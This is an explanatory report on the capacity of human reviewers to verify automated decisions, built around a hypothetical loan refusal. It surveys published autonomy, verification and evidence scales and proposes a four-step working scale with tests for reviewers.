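# Levels of Human Capacity to Verify Automated Decisions

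## What it means to verify an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a case that is made, or largely determined, by a computer system using fixed rules or a model trained on past data. Organisations use such systems to settle benefit claims, support diagnoses, sort job applicants and grant credit, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Often a human reviewer is responsible for checking the decision and may change it. Verification capacity is how much the reviewer can actually find out about the decision, which ranges from almost everything to nothing.

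In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to her bank for a loan of 12,000 euros. The bank's model estimates her chance of default at 11 percent, and the bank refuses anyone above 8 percent. An employee must confirm the refusal before the letter goes out. How much his confirmation verifies depends on the information he has.

### Three checks and a fresh decision

Suppose the employee sees only the word "refuse". He can press the button or leave it, but he cannot tell from the screen whether the refusal is right. He would need an independent reference, which is a standard for judging the decision that does not come from the system, such as a later event or a measurement. An outcome check compares the decision with an independent reference without looking at how the system reached it. A radiologist can make this check when the biopsy result comes back. For a loan, the natural reference is repayment,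 but the employee cannot use it to check a refusal because an applicant who gets no loan can neither repay nor default.

The gap is large in real lending. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalysed a German bank's records of 9,780 applications for consumer credit. The bank accepted 4,000 applications and saw 169 defaults, but it learned nothing about whether the other 5,780 applicants would have repaid. Because it had rejected the applicants it judged most likely to default, the accepted customers do not represent the rest well. Statistical corrections exist, but the one Bücker examined needs a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment and had no influence of its own on the lender's decision. None of the bank's 13 characteristics met this requirement, and neither did any in a far larger set from the US platform Lending Club, where 66 percent of the refused applications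 had credit scores below the lowest score that the platform funded. Researchers call the general problem "selective labels", because the decision determines which cases have an observed outcome. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests on approved applicants systematically misstate the accuracy and fairness of credit models for everyone who applies. The bank can therefore learn a good deal about its approvals by checking outcomes in bulk and after a delay, but very little about this refusal.

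If the employee has the file and the logs, he can see the application, the payslips, the credit bureau's report, the version of the model that ran and the values that went into it. He may notice that someone typed the applicant's monthly income as 2,100 euros where the payslip has 3,100, or that the bank had withdrawn that version of the model in March. This is a process check, which means inspecting inputs, rules, tests and records to see whether the system made the decision in the required way. It does not require anyone to know whether the applicant would have repaid, which makes it far more usable for refusals. The applicant can use some of the same material. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, points out that a person who knows which data went into a decision can object that an item was incorrect or irrelevant, or that something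 relevant was missing. But even when a process check finds every figure right and every procedure in order, the model may have put far too much weight on a recent change of address.

To discover that, the employee needs the grounds of the refusal. Suppose he learns that a short credit history and a missed payment two years ago pushed the estimate over the cut-off. He can check each ground separately, and when he looks up the missed payment, he finds that a fault in the bank's own payment system caused it. Reconstruction of reasoning means rebuilding the grounds on which the system reached a particular decision, so that a person can test each of them. A general account of how the model weighs income and credit history is not enough, because it does not show which factors decided this case. A list of reasons, however plausible, must also match what the model computed; otherwise the employee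 will test the wrong grounds. The ICO draws a related distinction in terms that can be confusing. Its "process-based" explanations concern good governance in design and use, while its "outcome-based" explanations concern the reasoning behind a particular result. An outcome-based explanation in that sense helps with reconstruction and is not an outcome check.

The employee could also put the model's answer aside, read the application and decide for himself. This is independent re-decision, which means deciding the case afresh from the evidence without relying on the system's answer or reasons. It is separate from the three checks, which together with "no check possible" form the four-step working scale. Re-deciding a loan takes skill at lending, which is different from the skill of telling good advice from bad. If the person reaches a different answer from the system, that alone does not show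 which of them is mistaken. Independence is also easily lost. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes testing for it by asking whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means. An employee who has already read "11 percent" may be unable to tell whether he could have. For tasks that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests that reviewers give their own decision before they see the system's.

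There is good evidence that people can have one of the two skills without the other. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used more than 41,000 recorded human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting fake videos, to compare two arrangements. In the first, people saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI decided separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. Berger and colleagues attribute this to people not distinguishing correct from incorrect advice well enough and using too little of it.

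Re-decision was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, people who received advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, while the tie-breaker used in re-decision went against the AI in only 47 percent of such cases. Re-decision still came out ahead overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases. It also needs people who can do the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all of them on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, where unaided people scored 51.1 percent, close to chance. Lending may present a similar problem, since the EDPS notes that reviewers in credit scoring often have no natural baseline from which to assess a decision independently.

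### Verification and judgement

All of this assumes that "wrong" has a settled meaning, which it often doesn't. The clearest example comes from evidence synthesis, a neighbouring field in which researchers gather and combine published medical studies and increasingly let AI sort and extract them. Frederickson's *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, a contribution to the November 2026 European conference of the health-economics society ISPOR, separates two tasks that usually go under one name. Verification means checking whether an output matches a target specified beforehand, such as whether the AI copied a figure correctly from an article or whether a study meets an eligibility criterion. Judgement means choosing the target, or the trade-off between errors. When a study is a borderline candidate, the right answer depends on whether missing a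 relevant study or including an irrelevant one would be worse for the review's purpose. Frederickson argues that adding a human reviewer does not resolve such a case unless someone makes the decision rule and the trade-off explicit. This is a conceptual analysis with no measurements of reviewers, so it supports the distinction but doesn't estimate how often organisations blur it.

The same distinction applies to the bank. An employee can verify whether the income in the system matches the payslip and whether 11 percent exceeds the cut-off, but whether 8 percent is the right cut-off is a matter of judgement. The answer depends on how many applicants the bank is willing to turn away, though they would have repaid, to avoid one default, and nobody can settle that by checking the log. An employee who overturns the refusal because he finds the bank too strict has applied a different, possibly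 better, standard rather than detected an error.

How much of a reviewer's task is verification can depend on how precisely the standard is defined. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer may need less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to decide whether it shows an infraction. If the authorities write down precisely what counts as an infraction, much of the harder task becomes verification. The EDPS therefore wants reviewers to have guidance criteria wherever a task lacks a clear ground truth. Without a fixed standard, it is hard to judge how well a reviewer performs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that identifying the true, unbiased outcome will be difficult if not impossible for many oversight decisions.

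### Whose capacity, and for which error

Verification capacity is the ability of specified people, with specified tools, evidence and time, to find out whether an automated decision is wrong. The definition includes these conditions because an employee with the payslips and twenty minutes can check things that he could not check with a button and thirty seconds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) identifies three preconditions for successful monitoring: the right information has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Any of these can fail alone. The credit bureau's report may be in a database that the employee cannot open, or he may overlook it on the fourth screen, or he may misread it.

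Poland's public employment service had several of these failures at once. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, while client advisers supervised it and could override its classifications. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and the display made it hard to assess whether a classification suited the individual. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Because an adviser may know that a classification is wrong but lack the power to change it, oversight requires the authority to act as well as the capacity to detect errors.

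The definition includes tools because results with and without them can differ widely. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff work alongside an automated checker. With the most informative checker, the organisation detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but its staff keep up no routine practice and detect only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, it detects 86.8 percent while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. These figures come from a numerical illustration, not a real workplace, but they show why "our staff catch 99 percent of errors" is incomplete without stating whether the checker is working. The paper uses "verification capacity" more narrowly, for what people can detect without the usual checker. Under the wider definition here,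 staff have one capacity with the checker and another without it, and an organisation ought to know both.

However, giving reviewers more material does not necessarily make them better able to verify a decision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps and leave a trace of those steps. People who had the full, wordy trace missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display made participants more confident in their decisions without meaningfully improving their accuracy, which arguably leaves a reviewer worse off.

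Time alone does not guarantee capacity either. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), on teams that approve the output of software agents, counts access to the primary material as part of capacity, because reviewers need that material to work out what a decision does, why, and how it can fail. It argues that as automated checks multiply, reviewers come to rely on the results of those checks and stop opening the originals, so their capacity shrinks even though headcount and hours stay the same. In the bank example, this would be an employee who has every right to open the file but has got used to glancing at a green tick marked "data complete".

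The capacity to verify also depends on the kind of error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem and distinguishes inaccurate outputs from unfair ones. The employee may catch nearly every mistyped income and still have no chance of noticing that the model refuses one group of applicants more often than it should. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring fairness between groups means looking across many decisions rather than at individual ones, so a colleague with the quarter's totals may find the unfairness but miss the typing error entirely. There is therefore no single answer to whether the bank can verify its refusals, but the bank could plant a few wrong income figures to test whether this employee can find them with the payslips and ten minutes.

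### Where the reviewer stands

Reviewers also differ in when they can act on a decision. Baum and Laux call a reviewer "in the loop" if no decision takes effect without that person's contribution. A reviewer "on the loop" monitors a system that runs by default and may intervene. A third kind of reviewer looks at decisions after they have taken effect and can mostly change only how the system handles later cases. The loan employee is in the loop because the refusal needs his confirmation. He would be on the loop if the letters went out automatically unless he stopped them within the hour. If he read a sample of last month's refusals, he would be reviewing afterwards, too late to prevent them.

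None of these positions guarantees the capacity to verify a decision, however a legal test treats them. The employee who sees only "refuse" is as much in the loop as one who has the whole file, and Baum and Laux say explicitly that a person who must approve every decision but does so without genuine judgement is not overseeing anything. Even a reviewer with the file, the time and the skill faces automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice because it comes from the system, or to miss what the system fails to flag. The EU's AI Act mentions only reliance on outputs, a definition that Laux and Ruschemeier consider scientifically simplified. Experts are also prone to automation bias, and in the research that Gan and Gan review, neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

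## What existing scales measure and how a scale of human capacity can be built

Engineers, computer scientists and auditors have published many scales with numbered levels. Most measure things such as how much a machine does alone, how often it requests human input, or how well a team documents its risks, rather than how much an organisation's reviewers can check. A bank could score well on any of these scales even if the employee who confirms its refusals has no way to identify a wrong one.

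### Scales of machine autonomy

The best-known scale comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At the lowest level, the human does the whole job. In the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without having to tell anyone. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by giving each of four functions its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A bank might fully automate the credit bureau query and the risk estimate but leave any refusal to an employee. Li, Liu and colleagues use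 the same four functions in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) to decide which stages of a task should keep a human or institutional check.

Both scales describe what the person does and what the computer does, so an employee who approves the computer's suggestions gets the same level whether or not he can tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, brings this approach to AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, and it names five levels after the user's role:

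- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and can take over any step.
- A consultant comments on a plan that the agent drafts and carries out.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The essay treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, because a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

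Low autonomy does not guarantee that the user can find errors. The essay's running example is a report on generative AI in the United States. An operator who asks the agent to summarise a source, but never opens the source, cannot tell whether the summary is right. An observer with a complete log and enough time might find an error in the summary, but too late to steer the agent. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers as an open problem.

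Its proposed method for assigning levels measures how much help an agent needs, so it would not show what users can detect either. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds more human involvement in each round until the agent completes enough tasks. Even if the agent needs no help, its user may still be unable to check its work.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) offer an explanation for the gap. Levels of autonomy usually place a person inside or outside a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and focus on who decides and who acts. But the failures that critics point to, such as people losing track of the situation, mostly concern orientation, where a person works out what is going on.

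### Human involvement as a kind of computation

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) grades how far a person's answers can shape the result. It borrows the "oracle machine" from computability theory, the study of what computers can calculate. An oracle machine is a computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source (here, the human) and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if the computation can branch at that point and at least two different final outputs are still possible. The power to stop the machine does not count, because stopping produces no output.

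This gives three classes of arrangement. In trivial monitoring, the machine may consult the person, but none of its queries is real. It computes a total function, so each input leads to a fixed output whatever the person replies, and the person can only let that output through or block it. In an endpoint action, the machine makes exactly one real query and adopts the answer as its output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, which turns a problem into a single question for the oracle. In an involved interaction, the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance, and goes on computing between them. This corresponds to a Turing reduction that is not also a many-one reduction.

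Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the classes with a route planner. A driver who receives one route and can follow or ignore it is a trivial monitor. If she chooses between the fastest route and the most fuel-efficient one, she performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, she says she wants to visit her sibling, answers questions about dates and luggage, and is eventually advised to take the train.

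They see the greatest potential in involved interaction, partly because a person who answers more queries has more chances to notice a problem before the final output. But they also explain why the number of questions proves little. A machine might ask "What is 1+1?", which it could answer itself, or ask for real judgement and then discard the reply. Under their definition, a question is not a real query if the reply cannot alter the output, but an outsider may struggle to establish whether it can. Two forms of interaction can also be mathematically equivalent even though a person can cope with only one of them. Twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one choice among 2<sup>20</sup> options, but nobody can choose sensibly from a list of 1,048,576 items.

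A person can influence a result without being able to detect an error in it. Chiodo and colleagues classify the fire alarm at Notre-Dame in April 2019 as an endpoint action, although the system did not use AI. The alarm sent the message "fire" without an exact location to an employee on his third day on the job. The guard who went to look climbed to the attic of the adjacent building, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. People had the decisive role but lacked the information and training to perform it.

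In the loan example, the employee may be able to change the decision without being able to detect errors in it, or may be able to detect errors but have little influence. If he can turn a refusal into an approval but sees only the word "refuse", he performs an endpoint action with no basis for it. If he has the payslips and the log but can only hold back the letter, he is a trivial monitor who could still find the mistyped income.

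### The source of the standard

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes Verification Autonomy Levels, the scale whose name is closest to the subject of this report. It grades methods for checking the output of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Yin surveyed 17 papers, reading only the abstracts of 11, and found that the field uses "level" in five senses. The word can refer to how finely a method divides an answer, how abstract the concepts are, what response a verdict triggers, which part of the system the method examines, or what ground truth the verdict rests on. Yin's scale covers only the last sense, the ground truth behind a verdict.

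An assessor answers three questions about a method:

1. Who declared the condition that the method checks? It may be the model under test, a fixed rule drawn from the problem, an objective source independent of the model, or a formal system that can decide the matter.
2. What does a pass guarantee? It may guarantee correctness, meaning that every proposed answer satisfies the condition, or completeness, meaning that no answer is missing.
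3. If the guarantee is completeness, does it cover one property, a whole domain or everything?

The answers determine the level.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own declaration | Nothing | A model reports that it has checked its answer |
| L1 | A fixed rule drawn from the problem | The answer matches the rule | A program confirms that the answer has the required form |
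| L2 | An independent, objective reference | The proposed answers are correct | Someone substitutes a proposed solution into an equation |
| L3 | A formal system that can decide one property | No answer is missing for that property | A program solves the whole equation and compares the sets of solutions |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Completeness within that domain | A programming language's compiler enforces its rules for safe use of memory |
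| L5 | A universal verifier | Completeness for any property | None, because an unrestricted verifier is impossible |

Yin sets a strict test of independence at L2. A second language model's answer counts only as L0, because the two models may make the same mistakes for the same reasons. Repeating a calculation by a fixed method confirms the calculation but not the answer, so it counts as L1 when there is no known correct answer. Yin also distinguishes a record that someone authorised an action from evidence that the action was right. The bank employee's click is only a record of authorisation, so an auditor who finds a click for every refusal cannot tell from the clicks how many refusals were correct.

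A simple equation shows the difference between correctness and completeness. Suppose someone claims that the solution of x² = 2x is x = 2. Substituting 2 gives 4 on both sides, which confirms that 2 is a solution. But x = 0 is also a solution, and substituting 2 cannot reveal it. If C is the set of proposed answers and P(x) means that x satisfies the condition, substitution can establish P(c) for every c in C, whereas completeness requires every x that satisfies P to be in C.

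Yin encountered this in an experiment where a system gave only 2 as the answer to a problem whose answers were 0 and 2. Substitution accepted the incomplete answer, but solving for all the answers and comparing them with the system's answer reveals the error. Checking more sample values does not fix this, because the missing answer may lie outside the sample. Missing answers outside the sample caused all three false passes in a run of 20 problems.

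A list of reasons can have the same gap. Suppose the bank's system gives a short credit history and a missed payment as its grounds, and the employee confirms both. He still does not know whether the list is complete, and a recent change of address may have counted for more than either. Yin argues that open questions about the world, such as diagnosis and legal analysis, cannot rise above L2 because no formal system captures everything that bears on them. Whether a refused applicant would have repaid seems to be such a question.

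A high level does not imply that a person can detect an error. Yin says that the levels do not measure reliability, and an L2 method can be more accurate than an L3 method on the cases both cover. An employee who sees "verified" from an L4 proof system may have good reason to trust the property it proved but be unable to find a mistake himself. A low-level method can also catch a problem that a person misses. In a small test on fictional medical cases, a handwritten rule at L1 or L2 that looked for conclusions lacking the necessary data flagged three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct.

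### Agreement between raters

A grade is of little use if it depends on who assigns it. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Yin had language models apply the scale to between 48 and 54 checking methods without seeing the author's grades. Under the refined instructions, the models agreed well with one another, with kappas of about 0.77 to 0.84. Agreement between a model and the author was much weaker. Kappa was 0.445 with the first version of the instructions and 0.549 and 0.434 in later rounds, all below the 0.7 that Yin counts as strong, so revising the instructions did not reliably help.

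The higher figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because language models may share a misreading of the instructions. For the same reason, the scale does not count one model's answer as an independent check on another's. No independent human raters have tried the scale yet, so nobody knows how well two auditors would agree.

The answers to the three questions determine the level, so the disagreement comes from how assessors interpret the method, especially who set its standard and what a pass guarantees. A scale for human reviewers would face the same difficulty if assessors graded reviewers from a written job description. Grading them on what they find in a test is safer.

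### Scales for evidence, tasks and teams

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) ranks the evidence an organisation has about an AI system in two hierarchies, much as medicine ranks types of study. The first concerns whether the system works as its designers intended. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are isolated measures such as accuracy (I1), checks across the design process (I2), formal analysis (I3), and evidence that combines performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty (I4). The second concerns whether the system's results hold up in use. Its levels, in the same order, are simulations (E1), benchmarks (E2), realistic trials (E3), tests with access to the system's internals (E4), and continuous monitoring (E5).

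A bank with I4 and E5 evidence may know a great deal about its model. The employee could use some of that evidence in a process check if he had access, but a high grade does not show that he can recognise a wrong refusal. Continuous monitoring of repayments also leaves out refused applicants.

Other scales grade the task. Li and colleagues call a task's output highly verifiable if checks on each output cover the stated criterion of correctness at the required error level. Verifiability is medium if the checks use samples or cover only part of the criterion, and low if the task depends mainly on contextual judgement. They combine this grade with three others, for the length and irreversibility of the task, disagreement about its goal, and the weight of accountability. The result is five tiers:

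- mechanically verifiable work, such as proof checking
- work that auditors can sample, such as preliminary risk screening
- long, open-ended tasks
- tasks that set goals
- decisions that an answerable person must sign, such as a medical sign-off

The tiers describe needs for oversight, and one task can belong to several tiers. A higher tier does not mean that anyone is better able to check the result. High verifiability implies that a suitable check exists, which most scales do not show, but the person responsible may lack the tools, time or skill to perform it.

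Li and colleagues also prove that if two cases leave identical records in a system and only one of them is wrong, a reviewer who reads only those records cannot be sure of judging both correctly. Adding more monitors that read the same records does not help. In their example, a bibliography entry with an author, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the work exists, and only a search of the literature can settle it. Likewise, an income of 2,100 euros looks the same in a bank's log whether the applicant earns that amount or someone mistyped 3,100, so the employee needs the payslip to check it.

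*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that delegate work to AI, grades verifiability similarly. Verifiability is high when checks are objective and can be automated, medium when checking takes effort, and low when it needs deep expertise or subjective judgement. The team also considers how well defined the task is, how serious an error would be and how well the AI has performed so far. If verifiability is high, the task is well defined, errors would be minor and the AI has performed well, the framework lets it work independently with occasional audits, so a high verifiability grade can lead to less human checking.

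Bara argues that verifying is generally easier than producing. A developer who could not write an optimal sorting algorithm can still verify that one works. The argument is convincing where the reviewer can recognise a correct result, as with a sorted list, but a refusal that should have been an approval looks no different from a correct refusal. Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field.

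Manheim and Homewood grade teams in a five-level maturity model adapted from one by Microsoft. At level 1, teams do not define the risks their controls are supposed to address. At level 3, they map risks and methods of supervision correctly and publicly, but do not monitor every important risk. At level 5, they have measures for all the appropriate risks they have identified, publish these measures before any use, even internal, and watch for new risks. Manheim and Homewood regard the ability to detect failures as the basic condition of oversight, but their level descriptions include no test of whether a reviewer has this ability.

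They also suggest a metric that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation, which would reveal a weak reviewer in a well-documented system. If supervision covers 90 percent of possible failures, reviewers detect half of those, and the team repairs 80 percent of what they detect, then the team corrects only 36 percent of failures (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36).

### The nearest published measures of human capacity

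No published scale appears to sort people's capacity to verify automated decisions into levels, but two works come close. One of them, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), scores benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, from 0 to 2 for their attention to user verification. A benchmark scores 0 if it grades only the quality of answers, 1 if it includes explanations or evidence without testing whether they help the user, and 2 if it explicitly measures whether the system supports users in checking, criticising or understanding an answer. The scale grades benchmarks, but the difference between 1 and 2 is also useful for grading people, because an organisation that gives its reviewers explanations has not yet shown that the reviewers can use them to find errors.

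Gan and Gan propose to measure people directly using d′ ("d-prime"), which describes how well someone separates wrong decisions from right ones. They would test the same people with and without their automated checker. They present this as proposed assessment questions, not a validated checklist. The resulting score is continuous and does not identify what kind of check allowed a reviewer to detect errors.

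### A four-step working scale

The scale below sorts capacity by the kind of check. It is meant to help explain the subject and is not a published standard. Nobody has validated it or measured whether assessors agree on its grades. It borrows the emphasis on an independent standard from Yin and the idea of testing people under stated conditions from Gan and Gan.

| Step | What the person can do | Evidence needed | Entry test | What can still pass |
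|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No check possible | Accept or block a decision without grounds | The output alone | None; this grade applies until the person passes another test | Almost any error |
| 1. Outcome check | Compare the decision with an independent reference | A later event, a measurement or an established answer | Find the mismatches in a mixed set of right and wrong decisions | Errors without a reference, errors in the reference, and right results reached by faulty means |
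| 2. Process check | Find departures from the required inputs, rules and procedure | Source documents, logs, version histories, test reports and written requirements | Find planted faults, such as a mistyped income or a withdrawn model version | A poor rule applied correctly, and faults that the available records do not reveal |
| 3. Reconstruction of reasoning | Identify the grounds that decided the case and test each one | Reasons that match the system's computation, and outside evidence about each reason | Predict the effect of changing a ground, and find planted false or missing grounds | Relevant facts that neither the system nor the reviewer has, and a badly chosen standard |

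A grade, like verification capacity, applies only to particular people, working conditions and kinds of error. The same reviewer can be at step 2 for mistyped incomes and at step 0 for a model that gives too much weight to an address. The steps are numbered from less to more capacity, but that order is open to dispute, so an assessor should test and record each kind of check separately. The scale does not cover independent re-decision.

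In each entry test, the organisation mixes decisions it knows to be right with decisions it knows to be wrong, and gives reviewers their normal material and time. It then compares the detection rate, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers flag, with the false-alarm rate, the share of right decisions that they flag by mistake. Both figures are necessary because someone who flags 30 percent of all cases at random will catch about 30 percent of the wrong ones without any capacity to verify them. To pass, a reviewer must have a detection rate that exceeds their false-alarm rate by a margin the organisation sets before the test.

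For step 1, the organisation must also show that an independent reference exists for the decisions in question. A second model trained on the same lending records would not qualify. Repayment does qualify, but a single repayment or default is weak evidence about whether a decision based on probability was right. If the bank lends to people with an estimated 5 percent chance of default, about one in twenty should default even when every estimate is right. The bank can check such estimates over a large group. This may show that the model underestimates the risk of default, without identifying the loans it should have refused.

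The test for step 2 should include faults that a reviewer cannot find from the system's log alone. A reviewer who finds a withdrawn model version in the log has shown that he can read it. To find the mistyped income, he must also open the payslip and compare the two figures.

Step 3 needs a more demanding test. The tester could remove the missed payment from a copy of the application, ask the employee whether the estimated risk would fall below 8 percent, and then run the model to check his answer. Other cases should include a false reason that he can discover by checking outside records. Some should omit the decisive reason from the displayed explanation, because an explanation can be correct but incomplete. An employee who can confirm the stated reasons but never notices that one is missing has not fully reconstructed the reasoning.

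A grade should lapse when the conditions behind it change, for example when the bank installs a new model, redesigns the screen or doubles the caseload. Bara's rule for the autonomy of AI systems would suit reviewers too. Promotion requires several cycles of good results, but a critical error leads to immediate demotion.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily raise the grade. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can reduce ordinary human slips but cannot help if the reviewers lack the understanding needed to find a given kind of failure. Two employees with the same payslips may catch more mistyped incomes than one, but neither will find out how much weight the model gave to an address.

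### Grading the loan refusal

The employee who sees only the word "refuse" is at step 0 for every kind of error. If the screen also shows the estimate of 11 percent and the limit of 8 percent, he can confirm that the system applied the limit correctly. This is a process check of one rule, and he is still at step 0 for errors in the applicant's income or in the estimate itself.

With the payslips, the file, the log and ten minutes, he can reach step 2 for the mistyped income and the withdrawn model version, if he finds such faults in a test. He cannot reach step 1 for this refusal, because a refused loan cannot be repaid or defaulted on, but the bank's risk department can reach it for approved loans as a group.

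If he also receives the grounds for the refusal, he may reach step 3. He can then discover that the missed payment was the bank's fault and work out whether the refusal would stand without it. If the explanation omits the change of address, he may still miss the factor that mattered most. He may also have no way of knowing that the applicant is about to start a better-paid job. He stays at step 0 for unfairness between groups, because a single file cannot show it.

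A bank that gave the employee the file but not the grounds could record his capacity like this: "Credit staff with payslips, the log and ten minutes: step 2 for mistyped incomes and withdrawn model versions, step 0 for excessive weights in the model; step 1 unavailable for individual refusals." An applicant or an auditor would learn considerably more from this than from the statement that a human reviews every decision.

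## The view that checking the outcome is what counts

The working scale ranks checking the outcome only one step above no check at all. Some writers on medicine and AI would object to that ranking. In their view, a wrong decision does the same harm whether or not anyone can explain it, so finding the wrong decisions is what protects a patient or a loan applicant. They value knowing how the system works only as far as it helps people find those decisions.

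### Reliance without understanding

The standard examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilizes mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, a paper against physicians' straightforward use of opaque AI, presents the argument from such cases as the best objection to its own position and credits it to the ethicist Alex John London. Trusting theory over results has even done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because a theory of breast cancer predicted that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

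Many clinicians seem comfortable with this. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews about software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most of the clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its result, as long as someone could guarantee high accuracy. One wanted to know less, because staff already had too much to take in.

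That guarantee is harder to give for software than for a drug. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. One objection it quotes is that a model's test results may not hold even at another hospital in the same city. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare the patient with the people in the training data, as she would with a drug trial, without an explanation of the output. This comparison works better for age or ethnicity than for lighting, which someone at the hospital has to notice.

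*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a regulator should authorise a specific use of a model, never the model in general. It cites a field experiment in which consultants with AI did better on many tasks than consultants without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution on one task beyond the AI's ability. By the same logic, a model's success at summarising loan files would not justify letting it refuse loans.

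The "fallacy" in the title of Konrad and colleagues' paper is the demand that insight into a model's internal workings should decide whether anyone may use it. They compare the model to a surgeon, who can operate without anyone having a theory of her cognition. She does need to provide evidence of competence in a defined role, and the authorities need ways to monitor her results and withdraw her licence. Konrad and colleagues also doubt that insight brings control. They report a gap of 53 percentage points in one clinical study between detecting a hazard in a model's internal representations and the model's output behaviour.

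People who hold this view say each use of a system must have a defined scope, independent checks on outputs, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a route of appeal for the people affected, and conditions set in advance for withdrawing it. They score each requirement 0 or 1 and take the lowest as the overall score, so excellent test results cannot make up for a missing right of appeal.

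Konrad and colleagues apply these headings to existing American rules and rate monitoring as weak in medicine and credit, the two fields where outcomes ought to matter most. In medicine, only 62 of 692 documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a prospective study of how the device performed after release. They rate credit well on reasons and appeals, but the public usually cannot see whether a lender's model is getting worse. These ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

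In fields where nobody can check the outputs, they would forbid autonomous use and allow the system to advise a named, accountable person. But the employee who sees only the word "refuse" can be named and held accountable and still have no way to identify a wrong refusal.

### Explanations as a way of checking answers

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies a similar standard to explanations, arguing that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The paper considers a single setting, in which an AI recommends an answer to one case and a person makes the final decision. Success there means "complementary performance", in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

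Their main example is a maze. If the AI only states that a way through exists, the person must trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. NP-complete problems are similar, in that finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is quick.

Even a poor AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80 percent of images correctly and an AI that classifies 10 percent correctly. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). The maze also shows the limits of checking an answer. A drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one of them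 hardly helps, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three.

The maze is the independent reference in this example, and the explanation shows the person where to look. Fok and Weld therefore care little whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the system computed. A path that the AI made up afterwards is just as useful if it leads to the exit.

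Most explanations in decision support show what influenced the model, for instance by highlighting words. Such an explanation can be plausible even when the answer is wrong, as when a model calls a film review positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, but the review ends in disappointment. A bad explanation can also accompany a right answer, and the person then either rejects the answer or has to solve the problem from scratch.

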